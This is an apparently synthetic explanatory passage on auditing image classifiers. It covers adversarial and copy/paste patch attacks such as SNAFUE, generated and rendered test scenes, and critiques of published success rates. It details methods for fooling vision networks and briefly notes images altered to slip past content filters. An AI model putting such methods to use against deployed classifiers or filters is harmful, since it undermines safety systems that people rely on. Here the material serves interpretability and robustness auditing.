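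Carter and colleagues tested ten pasted pictures for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the source class. The pictures changed the network's answer to the target class in about two in five images, or about one in two when the team chose the best corner and size for each image. The higher rate is relevant to someone trying to fool the network, but it overstates how often an object in an arbitrary place would cause the error. The team also pasted in patches of random noise to check that the pictures weren't working just by covering up the animal.

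Many comparisons gave no usable suspects, and the team tested only one network. An atlas also shows only activations that occurred in the sampled images. To find a new combination, such as a whale with a baseball, a person has to think of it while looking at the icons.

### Feature-level adversaries

Casper and colleagues automated more of this search in their 2021 paper. The auditor names a source class and a target class, and the program looks for an addition to source-class images that makes the vision network classify them as the target class. The program uses BigGAN, a generative adversarial network whose generator turns random numbers into images. It optimises the activations inside the generator rather than individual pixels, because changing those activations can change a whole shape or texture, which is easier for a person to describe.

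The paper describes three ways to insert the generated feature into an image. In a patch attack, the program generates a square picture and places it over a photograph. By default the square covers one sixteenth of the photograph, or 56 by 56 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. In a region attack, the generator also produces the source image, and the program replaces a square block of activations in one of the generator's layers. The remaining layers then blend the change into the scene. A generalized patch attack starts with a region attack. The program compares the image before and after, smooths the differences, and cuts out the 10% of pixels that changed most. It can then place this irregular shape over any other image. Patch attacks were generally the most successful of the three.

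All three use the same training objective:

minimise over δ the average, over random x, t and l, of L_x-ent[C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y_targ] + L_reg[A(x, δ, t, l)]

- δ is the change to the generator's activations, which is the only thing the program optimises.
- x is a source image, t is a random transformation such as blurring or rotation, and l is a random position. Region attacks keep the position fixed.
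- A combines these into the attacked image.
- C is the network being audited, and y_targ is the target class.
- L_x-ent is the cross-entropy loss, or minus the natural logarithm of the network's confidence in the target class. It is 4.6 at 1% confidence and 0.03 at 97%.
- L_reg is a set of penalties that make the feature easier to interpret.

The averaging matters for an audit because a patch trained on one photograph of a bee might work only because it covered the bee's head or matched the colour of that particular flower. Training on many photographs and positions forces the patch to use something that works across them. The random transformations applied to patches include changes of colour, blur, noise, rotation and perspective, which make it harder for the patch to depend on exact pixel values.

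In the basic version, L_reg always penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. That still leaves a problem for the auditor, because the easiest way to make a network answer "fly" may be to draw a fly. To find something less obvious, the team added three "disguise" terms:

L_reg(a) = λ1 TV(a) + λ2 L_logistic[D(P(a))] + λ3 H[C′(P(a))] − λ4 L_x-ent[C′(P(a)), y_targ]

Here a is the attacked image, and P(a) is the patch cut out of it and enlarged. TV is total variation, the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. D is BigGAN's discriminator, and L_logistic is high when D classifies the patch as fake. C′ is a second classifier, for which the team used adversarially trained networks. H is the entropy of its confidences, which is low when nearly all the confidence is in one class. The last term has a minus sign, so it rewards patches that C′ does not classify as the target. The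 weights of the terms are λ1 to λ4. Together, the disguise terms favour a realistic picture of some definite thing other than the target, and the training process determines what that thing is.

The disguises don't always work. One patch with the target class "pufferfish" looked like a crane (the bird), and the network classified it as a crane when given the patch alone. But the crane also had some of a pufferfish's colouring and pattern. Casper and colleagues suggest that shrinking the patch may hide the details of the crane and leave the pufferfish pattern more prominent. An auditor who concluded from this patch that the network associates cranes with pufferfish could therefore be wrong. The team used the basic version, without disguises, to get ideas for natural objects to paste, such as the traffic light that made the network classify a bee as a fly.

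### Tests on a ResNet50

The team compared seven versions of the patch attack on a ResNet50. One used the generator and all three disguise terms. Each of the other six left out either the generator, the discriminator term, the entropy term, the term against the target class, all three disguise terms, or the generator and all three terms. The last version is the adversarial patch method of Brown and colleagues (2017), which optimises pixels directly. For each version, the team chose target classes at random and generated patches until they had 250 that the network didn't classify as the target when the patch was shown alone. They then measured each patch's average effect over 100 source images.

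The pixel patches were the least effective at producing the target class, and only two versions produced a smaller share of disguised patches. Effectiveness varied widely within every version, partly because some target classes are easier to reach than others. The team also had another network, Inception-v3, classify the patches, and used its confidence as a rough measure of how realistic they looked. The full version and the version without the discriminator term did best on this measure, so that term may add little. The team agreed that the full version's disguises looked best, but did not ask outside raters.

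As baselines, they pasted in natural pictures of the target class. Whole pictures shrunk to patch size gave a mean confidence of 0.0024 in that class, and patches cut from the middle of such pictures gave 0.0018. An even split over 1,000 classes would give 0.001, so these natural pictures had almost no effect. The objects from the activation atlas did much better, but Carter and colleagues had chosen them for pairs of similar classes, while the target classes here were random. A real object may not work as well as the generated patch it resembles.

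The team next tested whether the patches would still work when printed. They made 100 more disguised patches, printed the ten with the highest mean confidence, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The network had classified all nine correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, the mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. This was more than half the patches' digital effectiveness. Printing and photographing change every pixel, so the result is good evidence that the best patches don't depend on exact pixel values. But the team tested only the best ten of 100 patches, and the large standard deviation means that the results varied greatly between photographs.

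All of these attacks require the network's weights. To test whether an auditor without the weights could still use patches and generalized patches, the team trained them against seven other networks at once, including a vision transformer, and then tried them on the ResNet50. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction reached a mean confidence above 0.1.

### Why the source class matters

Feature visualization for a class shows what is typical of that class, which is less useful when the auditor wants to know what would make the network confuse two similar classes. Suppose that large ears add five points to the scores of both "Indian elephant" and "African elephant", while blue colouring adds one point to "African elephant" only. An image optimised for the African elephant score will show plenty of large ears, because they raise that score most. But adding large ears to a photograph of an Indian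 elephant raises both scores equally, so only blue colouring can change the network's prediction.

Casper and colleagues' attacks on pictures of Indian elephants suggested that adding a blue object would change the ResNet50's answer to "African elephant", and pasting one in could have that effect. When they used feature visualization on each class separately, the African elephant images were no bluer than the Indian ones, and the images for "fly" likewise contained little that looked like a traffic light. Patches that made the network classify bees as flies also had different features from patches that made it classify traffic lights as flies.

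The comparison covered only four pairs of classes, with a handful of images for each, which the team judged by eye. It is also a little unfair to the activation atlas, which inspired the baseline, because an atlas comparison subtracts one class's scores from the other's and so would discount the ears too. The attack still has an advantage because it optimises the feature in actual source images, while the atlas relies on averages and on an approximation of their effect.

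The team reports that attacks succeeded less often, took longer and needed more human screening when they had to meet several requirements at once, such as working on any image, surviving transformations and staying disguised. To speed up screening, the *Red Teaming* paper trains the generator itself to produce a range of patches, instead of optimising one patch at a time. The results also depend on the quality of the generator, and BigGAN dates from 2018.

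### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) criticises pasted patches because they don't fit the rest of the image, and uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to generate the entire scene. Its sampling method adds no randomness after the start, so the initial noise and the text guidance fully determine the image. The program can then adjust both, much as feature visualization adjusts pixels.

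One of their objectives searches for an image that classifier f assigns to class y and classifier g does not, by maximising p_f(y | image) − p_g(y | image), where p is a classifier's confidence in the class. The team used it to compare a CLIP model, which was given the class names as text, with a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. CLIP classified waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge", and an ordinary spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". It made the same mistakes on real photographs of similar scenes, which the team found in a large collection of web images. They attribute the errors to the way CLIP represents compound names. The comparison can expose these mistakes because the ImageNet network is unlikely to make them, but it can't find an error that both classifiers make, such as a shortcut that they learned from the same training data.

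Adjusting noise and guidance produces images that a person still has to describe. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimises the words of the prompt instead. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the program uses the classifier's response to adjust the choice of words. A vision-language model then captions 50 of the images, and a second copy writes a report on the class's likely biases. The team visualised the five features most active for "dog sled" in the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50, and none of the visualisations included a sled.

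The team tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 images for each. In the 15 classes selected for their spurious features, DEXTER's prompts activated the class in 63 images on average, against 43 for a prompt with only the class name. In the other 15 classes, the averages were 88 and 86. This fits the idea that the optimised words add context the network relies on, but the results varied so much between classes that 15 are too few to be sure. Adding the main cue from a report to the prompt raised the class activation, which suggests that the reports weren't simply invented. The search takes about ten minutes per class, so all of ImageNet would take about a week.

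DEXTER needs the network's weights, but *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only its confidences. It generates an image from a prompt and compares the network's confidence in the target class with a moving average of earlier results. It turns the comparison into a written instruction, such as to make small adjustments or to change the subject. One language model suggests an edit and another rewrites the prompt. *UNBOX* also takes words from the most successful prompts and generates an image from each word alone to see which ones raise the confidence.

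With a ResNet50, water and sea animals were often enough to trigger "snorkel". With a vision transformer, general scenes of typing triggered "space bar", whether or not the key was visible. The team also measured how closely the words matched the class names, finding similarities of 0.64 for the ResNet50 and 0.49 for the transformer. This measure is awkward for an audit because, as the team notes, a low similarity may mean that the method failed or that it correctly found a network relying on something other than the object.

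UNBOX works poorly when the cue is hard to put into words, as it was for "howler monkey", whose ImageNet pictures often show a subtle mixture of shapes and dense foliage. It is also slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a class that uses all 1,000 allowed steps takes about four hours.

Both methods face the problem that Olah and colleagues described in 2017. On Waterbirds, UNBOX picked out "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds, which matches the known bias. But an image generator will usually draw a duck on water and a songbird on a branch anyway, so the same words might come up for a network that ignores the background. Retraining a classifier using these words raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 88.6%, which shows that they describe the bias in the data but not that UNBOX learned about it from the network.

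One check is to run the same method on a network without the bias. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues did this with classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one on balanced data and another on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. People rated DEXTER's reports 4.2 and 4.1 out of 5 for the biased classifier's two classes, and 3.9 for each of the balanced classifier's two. But the raters knew about the biases in advance, which may have made the reports seem more accurate. A harder test would be to hide this information and ask the raters to identify the biased classifier from the reports.

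## Testing a suspicion by pasting one natural image into another

When a generated patch makes a network classify bees as flies, a person can usually name a feature of the patch, such as coloured circles, but the patch may work because of a texture the person didn't notice. A copy/paste attack tests the named feature by pasting an ordinary photograph that contains it into another natural image. If a photograph of a traffic light also makes the network classify a bee as a fly, a hidden texture in the generated patch can't be the whole explanation.

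Combinations of real objects can also appear in front of a camera, which generated patches rarely do. Casper and colleagues note in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* that people have deliberately inserted smaller pictures into pornographic images to get them past automatic filters.

The first copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks, such as adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale so that the network classified it as a great white shark, took a lot of manual work. A person had to study the network, guess which object might work, find pictures of it and test them. By 2022 a program could do all of these steps, but not describe the result.

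### The procedure

The auditor first chooses a source class and a target class. If an earlier search has produced a suspicion, the auditor takes both classes from it. Otherwise the auditor can use the network's confusion matrix C, where C_ij is the network's mean confidence in class j over the validation images of class i. If the "photocopier" row has 0.70 for "photocopier", 0.12 for "printer" and less than 0.03 for every other class, "printer" is the obvious target, because copy/paste attacks work much better between classes that the network already tends to confuse. An auditor may still prefer a pair for which a mistake would be serious, such as red and yellow traffic lights for a self-driving car.

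The auditor next collects natural patches that show the suspected feature. Several photographs are better than one, because a single picture of a cat also contains a particular sofa and lighting. The auditor then pastes each patch at a random position into every available image of the source class, and runs the network on each image with and without the patch.

The auditor then computes the success rate, which is the share of images classified as the target after pasting minus the share before. The subtraction matters most for classes the network easily confuses. If the network already classifies 12 of 50 photocopiers as printers, and 30 of them once a cat is pasted in, the success rate is 36 percentage points, not 60. The rate is also imprecise with only 50 images. A patch that works on half of all photocopiers will typically score anywhere from 36% to 64% on a sample of 50, even if the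 network never makes the mistake without the patch.

Placing patches at random keeps the auditor from choosing, even unconsciously, the spot that works best, but the patch often hides the object. In the experiments described below, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels covers about 15% of an image of 256 by 256 pixels, and a randomly placed patch covers the exact centre about 40% of the time. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) notes that people expect a patch over the main object to do more harm than one over the background, but that earlier benchmarks offered only sparse evidence for this. To measure the effect, it pastes ten generated patches, at three sizes, across a dense grid of positions on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. An auditor with a handful of natural patches can run a similar test on a small scale by recording each position and computing separate success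 rates for patches that cover the object and patches that miss it.

### Controls

The success rate compares each image before and after pasting. This doesn't separate the effect of a cat from the effect of covering part of a photocopier, so the auditor also needs to paste in other things.

| What the auditor pastes in | What its success rate estimates |
|---|---|
| Noise or a plain square of the same size | How often hiding part of the image is enough |
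| Unrelated natural photographs, selected in the same way as the suspects | How often an arbitrary object works |
| Pieces of target-class images | How often actual evidence of the target works at this size |

Suppose the cats score 36 points, plain squares 8, unrelated photographs 12 and pieces of printers 45. The cats score much higher than the unrelated photographs and nearly as high as the pieces of printers. If the unrelated photographs scored 33 instead, it would hardly matter that the pasted images were cats, and the auditor would have learned that the network is bad at recognising partly hidden photocopiers.

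Plain squares can themselves cause odd errors, as when the ResNet50 labelled a partly covered corgi "doormat", so unrelated photographs are a better control if the auditor can use only one. Pasting the suspected object into images of other classes can also show whether the error depends on the source class or whether the object shifts predictions towards the target class in almost any image.

### The bee and the traffic light

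The traffic light example shows that a copy/paste attack can be very persuasive even though one successful image establishes little. When Casper and colleagues pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the ResNet50's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

The team tried only ten natural patches for this attack. It then displayed the six images, out of 50 bee photographs, on which confidence in "fly" rose most, and gave the mean confidence before and after for those six. The result therefore shows that a traffic light can have this effect on some bee photographs, but it gives no success rate for bee photographs in general.

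Taking the top six of 50 images can make an effect look much larger than it is. Suppose a patch raises the target confidence by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between images. If the increases follow a normal distribution, the top six will average more than 40 points. Trying several patches and keeping the best one exaggerates the effect further.

Whether a patch changes the network's answer also depends on how confident the network was beforehand. If it gave 55% to "bee" and 45% to "fly", the scores of the two classes would differ by only ln(55/45), or 0.2, and a patch that shifted this difference by one unit toward "fly" would change the answer. If it gave 99% to "bee" and 1% to "fly", the difference would be ln(99/1), or 4.6, and the same patch would fail. An auditor should therefore report the network's initial confidence in the source class, or at least include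 images on which it was confident.

The team also tried the reverse, using bees to make traffic lights look like flies. It did not claim that these examples were real errors, and the later *Red Teaming* paper counts the attempt as unsuccessful. An association found in one source class may not carry over to another, even when the same two objects appear.

To learn how common such mistakes are, the team needed a method that didn't depend on someone thinking of traffic lights.

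### Automating the search with SNAFUE

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* introduced that method, called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). An embedding here is the list of activations an image produces in the network's penultimate layer. Casper and colleagues used an ImageNet ResNet18, which is a smaller version of the ResNet50 and has 512 units in its penultimate layer. SNAFUE takes a source class and a target class, and works as follows.

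1. It trains 30 synthetic patches with an image generator, as in the feature-level attacks described earlier, and keeps the ten that work best.
2. It runs these ten patches through the network to get their embeddings. It does the same for a pool of 265,457 natural images, which it needs to process only once for all attacks.
3. It weights the synthetic embeddings to emphasise what the ten patches have in common.
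4. It computes the cosine similarity between every natural image and every synthetic patch. It discards natural images for which the network ranks the target class among its ten most likely answers, and keeps the 300 others that most resemble any of the ten patches.
5. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into all 50 validation images of the source class, and keeps the ten that raise the network's confidence in the target class most.

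Steps 2 to 4 use the network's own activations to measure similarity. A photograph of a cat may look nothing like a synthetic patch to a person, but if both produce similar activations, the classifier head receives nearly the same information from each. This similarity is only a guide, because the network processes each picture by itself in step 2 and as part of a larger scene in step 5. Step 5 therefore tests the candidates directly.

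Step 4 tries to filter out pictures that look like the target, because pasting a printer into a picture of a photocopier and getting the answer "printer" would reveal nothing. Some get through anyway, which makes it harder to tell what caused an error.

The pool combined the ImageNet validation set with TinyImageNet, OpenSurfaces and the rest of Broden, plus four pictures for a separate test. The listed sizes add up to 245,457, exactly 20,000 short of the stated total, so one of the printed numbers is presumably wrong, though this doesn't affect how the method works.

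The weighting in step 3 uses two formulas. The first gives each unit j of the penultimate layer a weight w_j:

w_j = 1 − cv_j if cv_j is at most 1, and 0 otherwise

Here cv_j is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the unit's activation across the ten synthetic patches divided by its mean. If a unit averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its cv is 0.25 and its weight is 0.75. If the standard deviation is 2.5, the cv is 1.25 and the program ignores the unit. A unit that responds strongly to all ten patches probably represents something essential to them. If it responds to only a few, it may reflect chance differences in how those patches were generated.

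The second formula is meant to give more influence to successful patches:

h_i = (δ_i − δ_min) / (δ_max − δ_min)

where δ_i is the average rise in target confidence that synthetic patch i produces. The program multiplies all of patch i's activations by h_i. As printed, this step has almost no effect. Multiplying a whole list by a positive number leaves its direction unchanged, and so its cosine similarities too. The only patch affected is the weakest, whose weight is zero. The first formula does change the direction, because it gives different weights to different units.

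SNAFUE's main advantage is speed. Testing every image in the pool on 50 source images would take about 13 million runs of the network for each pair of classes, while SNAFUE's screening takes 15,000. Training the synthetic patches takes longer than the screening, since each patch requires 64 batches of 32 insertions.

### How often the patches worked

The *Red Teaming* paper first checked whether SNAFUE could reproduce, without human help, all nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks that its authors knew of. Three came from the activation atlas, three from MILAN and three from the 2021 paper. SNAFUE found successful natural patches for all nine, and in most cases they showed features similar to those people had originally identified. It also found features that nobody had reported. The activation atlas and the 2021 paper had studied an InceptionV1 and a ResNet50, so different networks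 trained on ImageNet seem to share some of these associations. But this is an easier test than finding new attacks, because all nine were already known to work on some network.

For a broader search, Casper and colleagues used each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as a source and the five classes most often confused with it as targets. That gave 5,000 pairs and, with ten patches per pair, 50,000 natural patches. They also attacked 100 pairs of unrelated classes, with ten kinds of clothing as sources and ten traffic-related objects as targets.

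| Patches | Number tested | Success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE, similar classes, all patches | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| Centre crops of target-class images, similar classes | not stated | 10.4% |
| SNAFUE, similar classes, best patch for each pair | 5,000 | 963 (19.3%) |
| SNAFUE, clothing to traffic objects | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

The paper prints the third percentage as 19.5%, but 963 divided by 5,000 is 19.3%.

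If "best" means the patch with the highest success rate, then all 3,451 successful patches belong to those 963 pairs, an average of about 3.6 of the ten patches per pair. In the remaining pairs, about four-fifths of the total, no patch reached 50%. An auditor could use this to decide which pairs to examine more closely. A pair in which several similar-looking photographs succeed is a much better lead than a pair with one success among ten unrelated pictures.

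The only control is a set of crops from target-class images. The team screened these at the same ratio as SNAFUE's patches, so both groups benefited equally from selection. SNAFUE's patches, which were chosen to exclude the target, succeeded about two thirds as often as the crops. Their 6.9% success rate is better than it looks, because even pieces of the target itself rarely make the network predict the target class when pasted in at this size.

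However, the control can't show how much SNAFUE's search contributed. To measure that, the team would have had to draw 300 natural images at random for each pair, remove those resembling the target, and keep the best ten in the same way. If those patches had also reached 50% in 6% of cases, matching embeddings would have added almost nothing. The crops also don't measure how often hiding part of the object is enough to change the prediction, which could easily happen when the classes are closely related and the patch covers a distinctive detail.

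Similar crops had almost no effect in the 2021 paper, but they covered about 6% of the image instead of 15%, the target classes were chosen at random, and nobody had screened the crops. The difference in results suggests that a success rate means little unless it is reported with the patch size, the choice of classes and the number of patches tried.

The paper also reports that in all but one of the 5,000 similar pairs, at least one natural patch fooled the network on at least one source image. This result is weaker than it sounds, because testing ten patches on 50 images gives each pair 500 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, 99.3% of the pairs would produce at least one success.

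### Clothing and traffic

The clothing experiment came from a concern about vehicles that fail to detect pedestrians. People usually wear clothes, so the team tested whether pasting a patch into a picture of a jersey or a trenchcoat could make the network classify it as a traffic light or street sign. Synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the source images, while natural ones usually failed, and only one of 1,000 reached a 50% success rate.

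Of the natural patches, 54% fooled the network on at least one image, and 87 of the 100 pairs had such a patch. Each patch was tested on 50 images, so a success rate of about 1.5% per image would be enough to produce the 54% figure. A vehicle that made this kind of mistake 1.5% of the time could still be dangerous, but an ImageNet classifier that names clothes is only loosely comparable to a system that has to locate people on a road.

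The gap between synthetic and natural patches matters more for an audit, because a synthetic patch can change the network's label from "jersey" to "traffic light" by combining patterns that no single photograph contains. A successful synthetic patch is therefore weak evidence that a natural feature would cause the same error, especially between unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues leave open whether their search missed natural patches that work or whether few exist.

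### Why the winners need fresh images

Keeping the best ten of 300 patches creates a problem even if every measurement is honest. Suppose all 300 are useless, in the sense that each would produce the target answer on only 2% of source images in the long run. On 50 images, a patch then has one success on average, but some will be luckier. The probability that a particular patch gets five or more is

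P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − Σ C(50, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(50−k), summed over k = 0 to 4, which is about 0.0032

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 50. Multiplied by 300 patches, this gives 0.96. So about one useless patch will show a success rate of 10%, five times its true rate. The ten luckiest patches will average about 7%. If the auditor tries the same ten on new images, they will go back to about 2%.

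SNAFUE's published rates appear to have this weakness. The screening used all 50 validation images of the source class. The success rates also come from 50 source images per class, and the paper mentions no separate set, so the images were probably the same, though the random positions may have been new. The published rates are therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

Luck can't explain most of the result, though. A patch with a true rate of 2% has practically no chance of succeeding on 25 of 50 images. Luck matters more for patches that are fairly good. One with a true rate of 40% has about a 10% chance of scoring 50% or more, so some of the 3,451 successful patches probably have true rates just below 50%. The comparison with target-class crops is less affected, because the team screened both groups in the same proportion.

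The same problem affects a test of how many patches to screen. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on 100 random pairs of classes and found that the selected patches performed better when they screened more candidates. Some of this improvement is surely real, since a larger set is more likely to include a good patch. But useless patches would show the same trend, because the best score among 1,000 patches is usually higher than the best among 100 by chance alone. Separating the two effects requires testing the selected patches on new images.

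The simplest way to get fresh test images is to screen patches on 25 images and measure the most successful ones on the other 25, though a measured rate near 50% then has a standard error of ten percentage points. New photographs from the setting where the network will be used are better, and at the packing plant they would be easy to take. Training images are a poor substitute because training has already adjusted the network's weights to classify them correctly. The auditor should also decide on the number of patches beforehand and report all of them, including the failures. Casper and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the examples they display.

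### What the search can miss

SNAFUE can only find features that appear in its pool of natural images. ImageNet and Broden contain cats, cars and fabrics, but probably not the blue trays used in a particular packing plant. The pool needs no labels, so an auditor who notices such a gap can easily fill it by adding photographs of trays, belts, gloves and anything else the camera will see, or even computer-generated patterns.

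The program may also miss the right picture when it is in the pool. To test this, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet18 to learn four planted bugs, each linking a small picture to a wrong class, and added the four pictures to the pool. The clownfish ranked 63rd in similarity to the synthetic patches, the strawberry 2,592nd, the green star 2,899th and the smiley face 36,106th. The program screens only the top 300, so it recovered just the clownfish. For the strawberry bug, it selected goldfish of a similar colour instead.

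Screening 3,000 candidates would have included three of the four pictures, but it would have required 150,000 runs of the network per pair instead of 15,000. It would also have given the auditor ten times as many chances to be misled by a patch that worked by chance, which is another reason to keep fresh images in reserve.

The rule that removes target-like pictures would normally also remove a picture that the network has learned to treat as the target. If the bugged network classifies a smiley face shown alone as the target class, the filter would discard it, even though this is what the auditor wants to find. The team avoided this by filtering with a clean copy of the network from before the bugs were planted, which a real auditor doesn't have. An auditor could instead filter with a network trained on different data, or have a person look at the discarded pictures that don't show the target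 object.

SNAFUE's weighting suits errors with one dominant cause, but it also works poorly when several different features cause the same error. Suppose five of the ten synthetic patches contain stripes and the other five contain a blue background, and that one unit has an activation of 2 for stripes and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 1.05, so its cv is above 1 and its weight is zero. The unit for blue also gets a weight of zero, so the program ignores both causes. If nine patches contained stripes and one contained a blue background, the stripe unit would get a weight of 0.65, and the blue unit would still get zero.

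Making more synthetic patches doesn't seem to help much. Any number from 4 to 64 gave similar results, and the team suggests that many of the patches exploit the same weakness. Using only a few patches saves compute, but the method will miss any weakness that none of them exploits. An auditor could group the patches by similarity and run the search separately for each group, so that averaging doesn't hide a minority feature.

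Someone also has to describe what the ten winning pictures share. The *Red Teaming* paper tried to automate this by having the captioning model BLIP describe each picture and asking ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to summarise the captions. This worked for cats and young children. For black-and-white objects and red cars, it named the objects but missed some of their shared qualities, and for stripes it found no common theme. People did clearly better. Those models are now several generations old, but part of the difficulty comes from the procedure. Captions mention what is in a picture, and a summary based only on them can't identify stripes that they leave out.

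### Testing with whole photographs

SNAFUE's rates describe one convolutional network and may not apply to a current vision transformer. Work on newer models often tests suspicions without pasting. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, looked for internal components of CLIP that contributed much more to a confident answer than they typically do for genuine images of the predicted class. A program flagged these components, and people then inspected what they represented.

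The team tested each suspected feature with distractors, which are whole images that contain the feature but not the class. These included 50 ImageNet artefacts known from earlier research. One AUC measured how reliably the model scored true images of the class above the distractors, and a second measured how reliably it scored true images above images of unrelated ImageNet classes. The second AUC is a control, because a model that does badly on both may simply be bad at recognising the class. Larger CLIP models did better on both.

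A whole photograph used as a distractor has no pasted edges and doesn't cover part of another image, so it avoids some of the problems of a copy/paste attack. Distractors are better for testing a feature that triggers an answer by itself. But a picture of a traffic light alone can't show what happens when a bee is next to it, so pasting is better for testing a feature that changes the answer only in a particular setting.

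Dreyer and colleagues also found that written words in images were a recurring cause of error, and that CLIP handled them significantly worse than simple classifiers trained on its image activations did. An auditor who pastes patches into images for a CLIP-type model should therefore include photographs of labels, signs and packaging, because a search pool of mainly objects and textures may contain too few.

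## Testing a suspicion with edited or generated scenes

A copy/paste attack can't test a suspicion about something with no outline, such as dim light or an odd camera angle. An auditor can test these by editing a photograph or generating a new picture to make a coherent scene. This also avoids the problems of pasting, which leaves hard edges and hides objects.

The ideal result is a counterfactual image, in which only one property has changed. Editing programs often change more. If an auditor asks for a blue tray under an apple, the program may also darken the apple's skin, and either change could explain the network's new answer. The auditor therefore has to check that only the intended property changed and that the original label is still right.

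### Two hundred edited apples

Suppose the packing plant's auditor takes 200 photographs of sound apples on the grey belt and has an image editor replace the belt with a blue tray. Two people then compare each photograph with its edited version, without seeing the network's answers, and reject 60 of the edits.

| Edits | Number | Called bruised before | Called bruised after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
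| All | 200 | 8 | 90 | 41 points |
| Rejected, brown mark on the apple | 40 | 1 | 38 | 92.5 points |
| Rejected, belt still partly grey | 20 | 0 | 3 | 15 points |
| Accepted | 140 | 7 | 49 | 30 points |

The measured effect falls from 41 to 30 points. The brown marks had inflated it, because "bruised" is arguably the right answer for those 40 pictures. The partly grey belts had reduced it slightly, because those pictures barely tested the suspicion. The "before" figure in the last row has to come from the same 140 photographs, since apples that are hard to edit may also be hard to classify.

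The reviewers shouldn't see the network's outputs, because they might look harder for faults in the pictures it misclassified. They also can't reject changes that people can't see, such as a fine texture that the editor leaves across the whole image. To measure the effect of those changes, the auditor can have the same program replace the grey belt with another grey belt. If the network then classifies 14 of the 140 apples as bruised, the editing itself accounts for 5 of the 30 points and the colour accounts for the other 25.

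### Rendering a scene from 3D models

A renderer, a program that computes how a 3D scene would look to a camera, gives the auditor the most control. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) is a testing framework built around one. The auditor supplies 3D models of objects and a set of environments, then chooses which properties can vary, such as the object's orientation or texture. A search program selects combinations, renders them and records the network's outputs. The auditor knows the true label because they chose the object.

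The team used the framework to test a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They noticed it recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so the team suspected the network relied on the coffee. They rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, keeping the viewpoint fixed for each comparison. The network gave the same answer for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and it was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. Testing the suspicion took one person less than a day.

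In a second experiment, the team rendered the mug in 408 environments. Unexpectedly, the network did best in front of skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities. If it had relied on familiar surroundings, indoor scenes should have helped. Accuracy was lower when the background had more edges, so clutter is a better explanation. An auditor who had compared only one kitchen with one field could easily have reported a link between kitchens and a particular wrong answer.

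Changing one setting in a renderer can still alter several things in the picture. The environments in these tests also light the object, so a new background changes the colours and shadows on the mug. The network may also have trouble recognising the 3D model itself. To check this, the team rendered each object in an easy pose on plain white. The network recognised the lemon and the baseball every time, but the mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. The mug experiments therefore used an object that the network usually failed to recognise even in an easy setting. Some of the answers counted as errors, such as "cup", are also close to correct.

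To see whether the results held outside the simulation, the team recreated rendered scenes with real objects in a studio. For each object, they chose five scenes that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Random guessing would have agreed about 50% of the time, because half of the chosen scenes were failures. This is good evidence that rendered failures can predict real ones. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer, whose reflections are hard to simulate.

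### Generating scenes from a description

Rendering requires a 3D model of everything in the scene. An image generator needs only a description, which is how Păduraru and colleagues tested peafowl next to firemen. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, automated both the search for suspects and the test. They looked for a description z that makes errors more common for a class y:

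P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y)

Here f(x) is the network's answer for a generated image x. The left side is the error rate on images of class y that match the description, and the right side is the error rate on images generated from the class name alone. The procedure has four steps.

1. Generate many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and collect the ones that the network gets wrong.
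2. Have a captioning model describe those images in a few short sentences.
3. Generate new images from the caption and measure the error rate again.
4. Test each sentence of the caption separately, then drop adjectives, to find the shortest description that still causes errors.

The team tried this on a ResNet-50 with three pairs of classes.

| True class | Added description | Suspected wrong answer | Rate, plain prompt | Rate, with description |
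|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | The background is green | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly | It is on a flower | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | It is in a net | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

The team reports the last two increases as 497-fold and 3,721-fold, but these ratios are large mainly because the starting rates are tiny. More than 98% of the generated crayfish in nets were still not classified as chainlink fences. The generated pictures were also unusually easy to classify. The network misclassified 0.48% of the plain fly images, but 8% of ImageNet's test photographs of flies. The rates in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how often the errors would occur in deployment.

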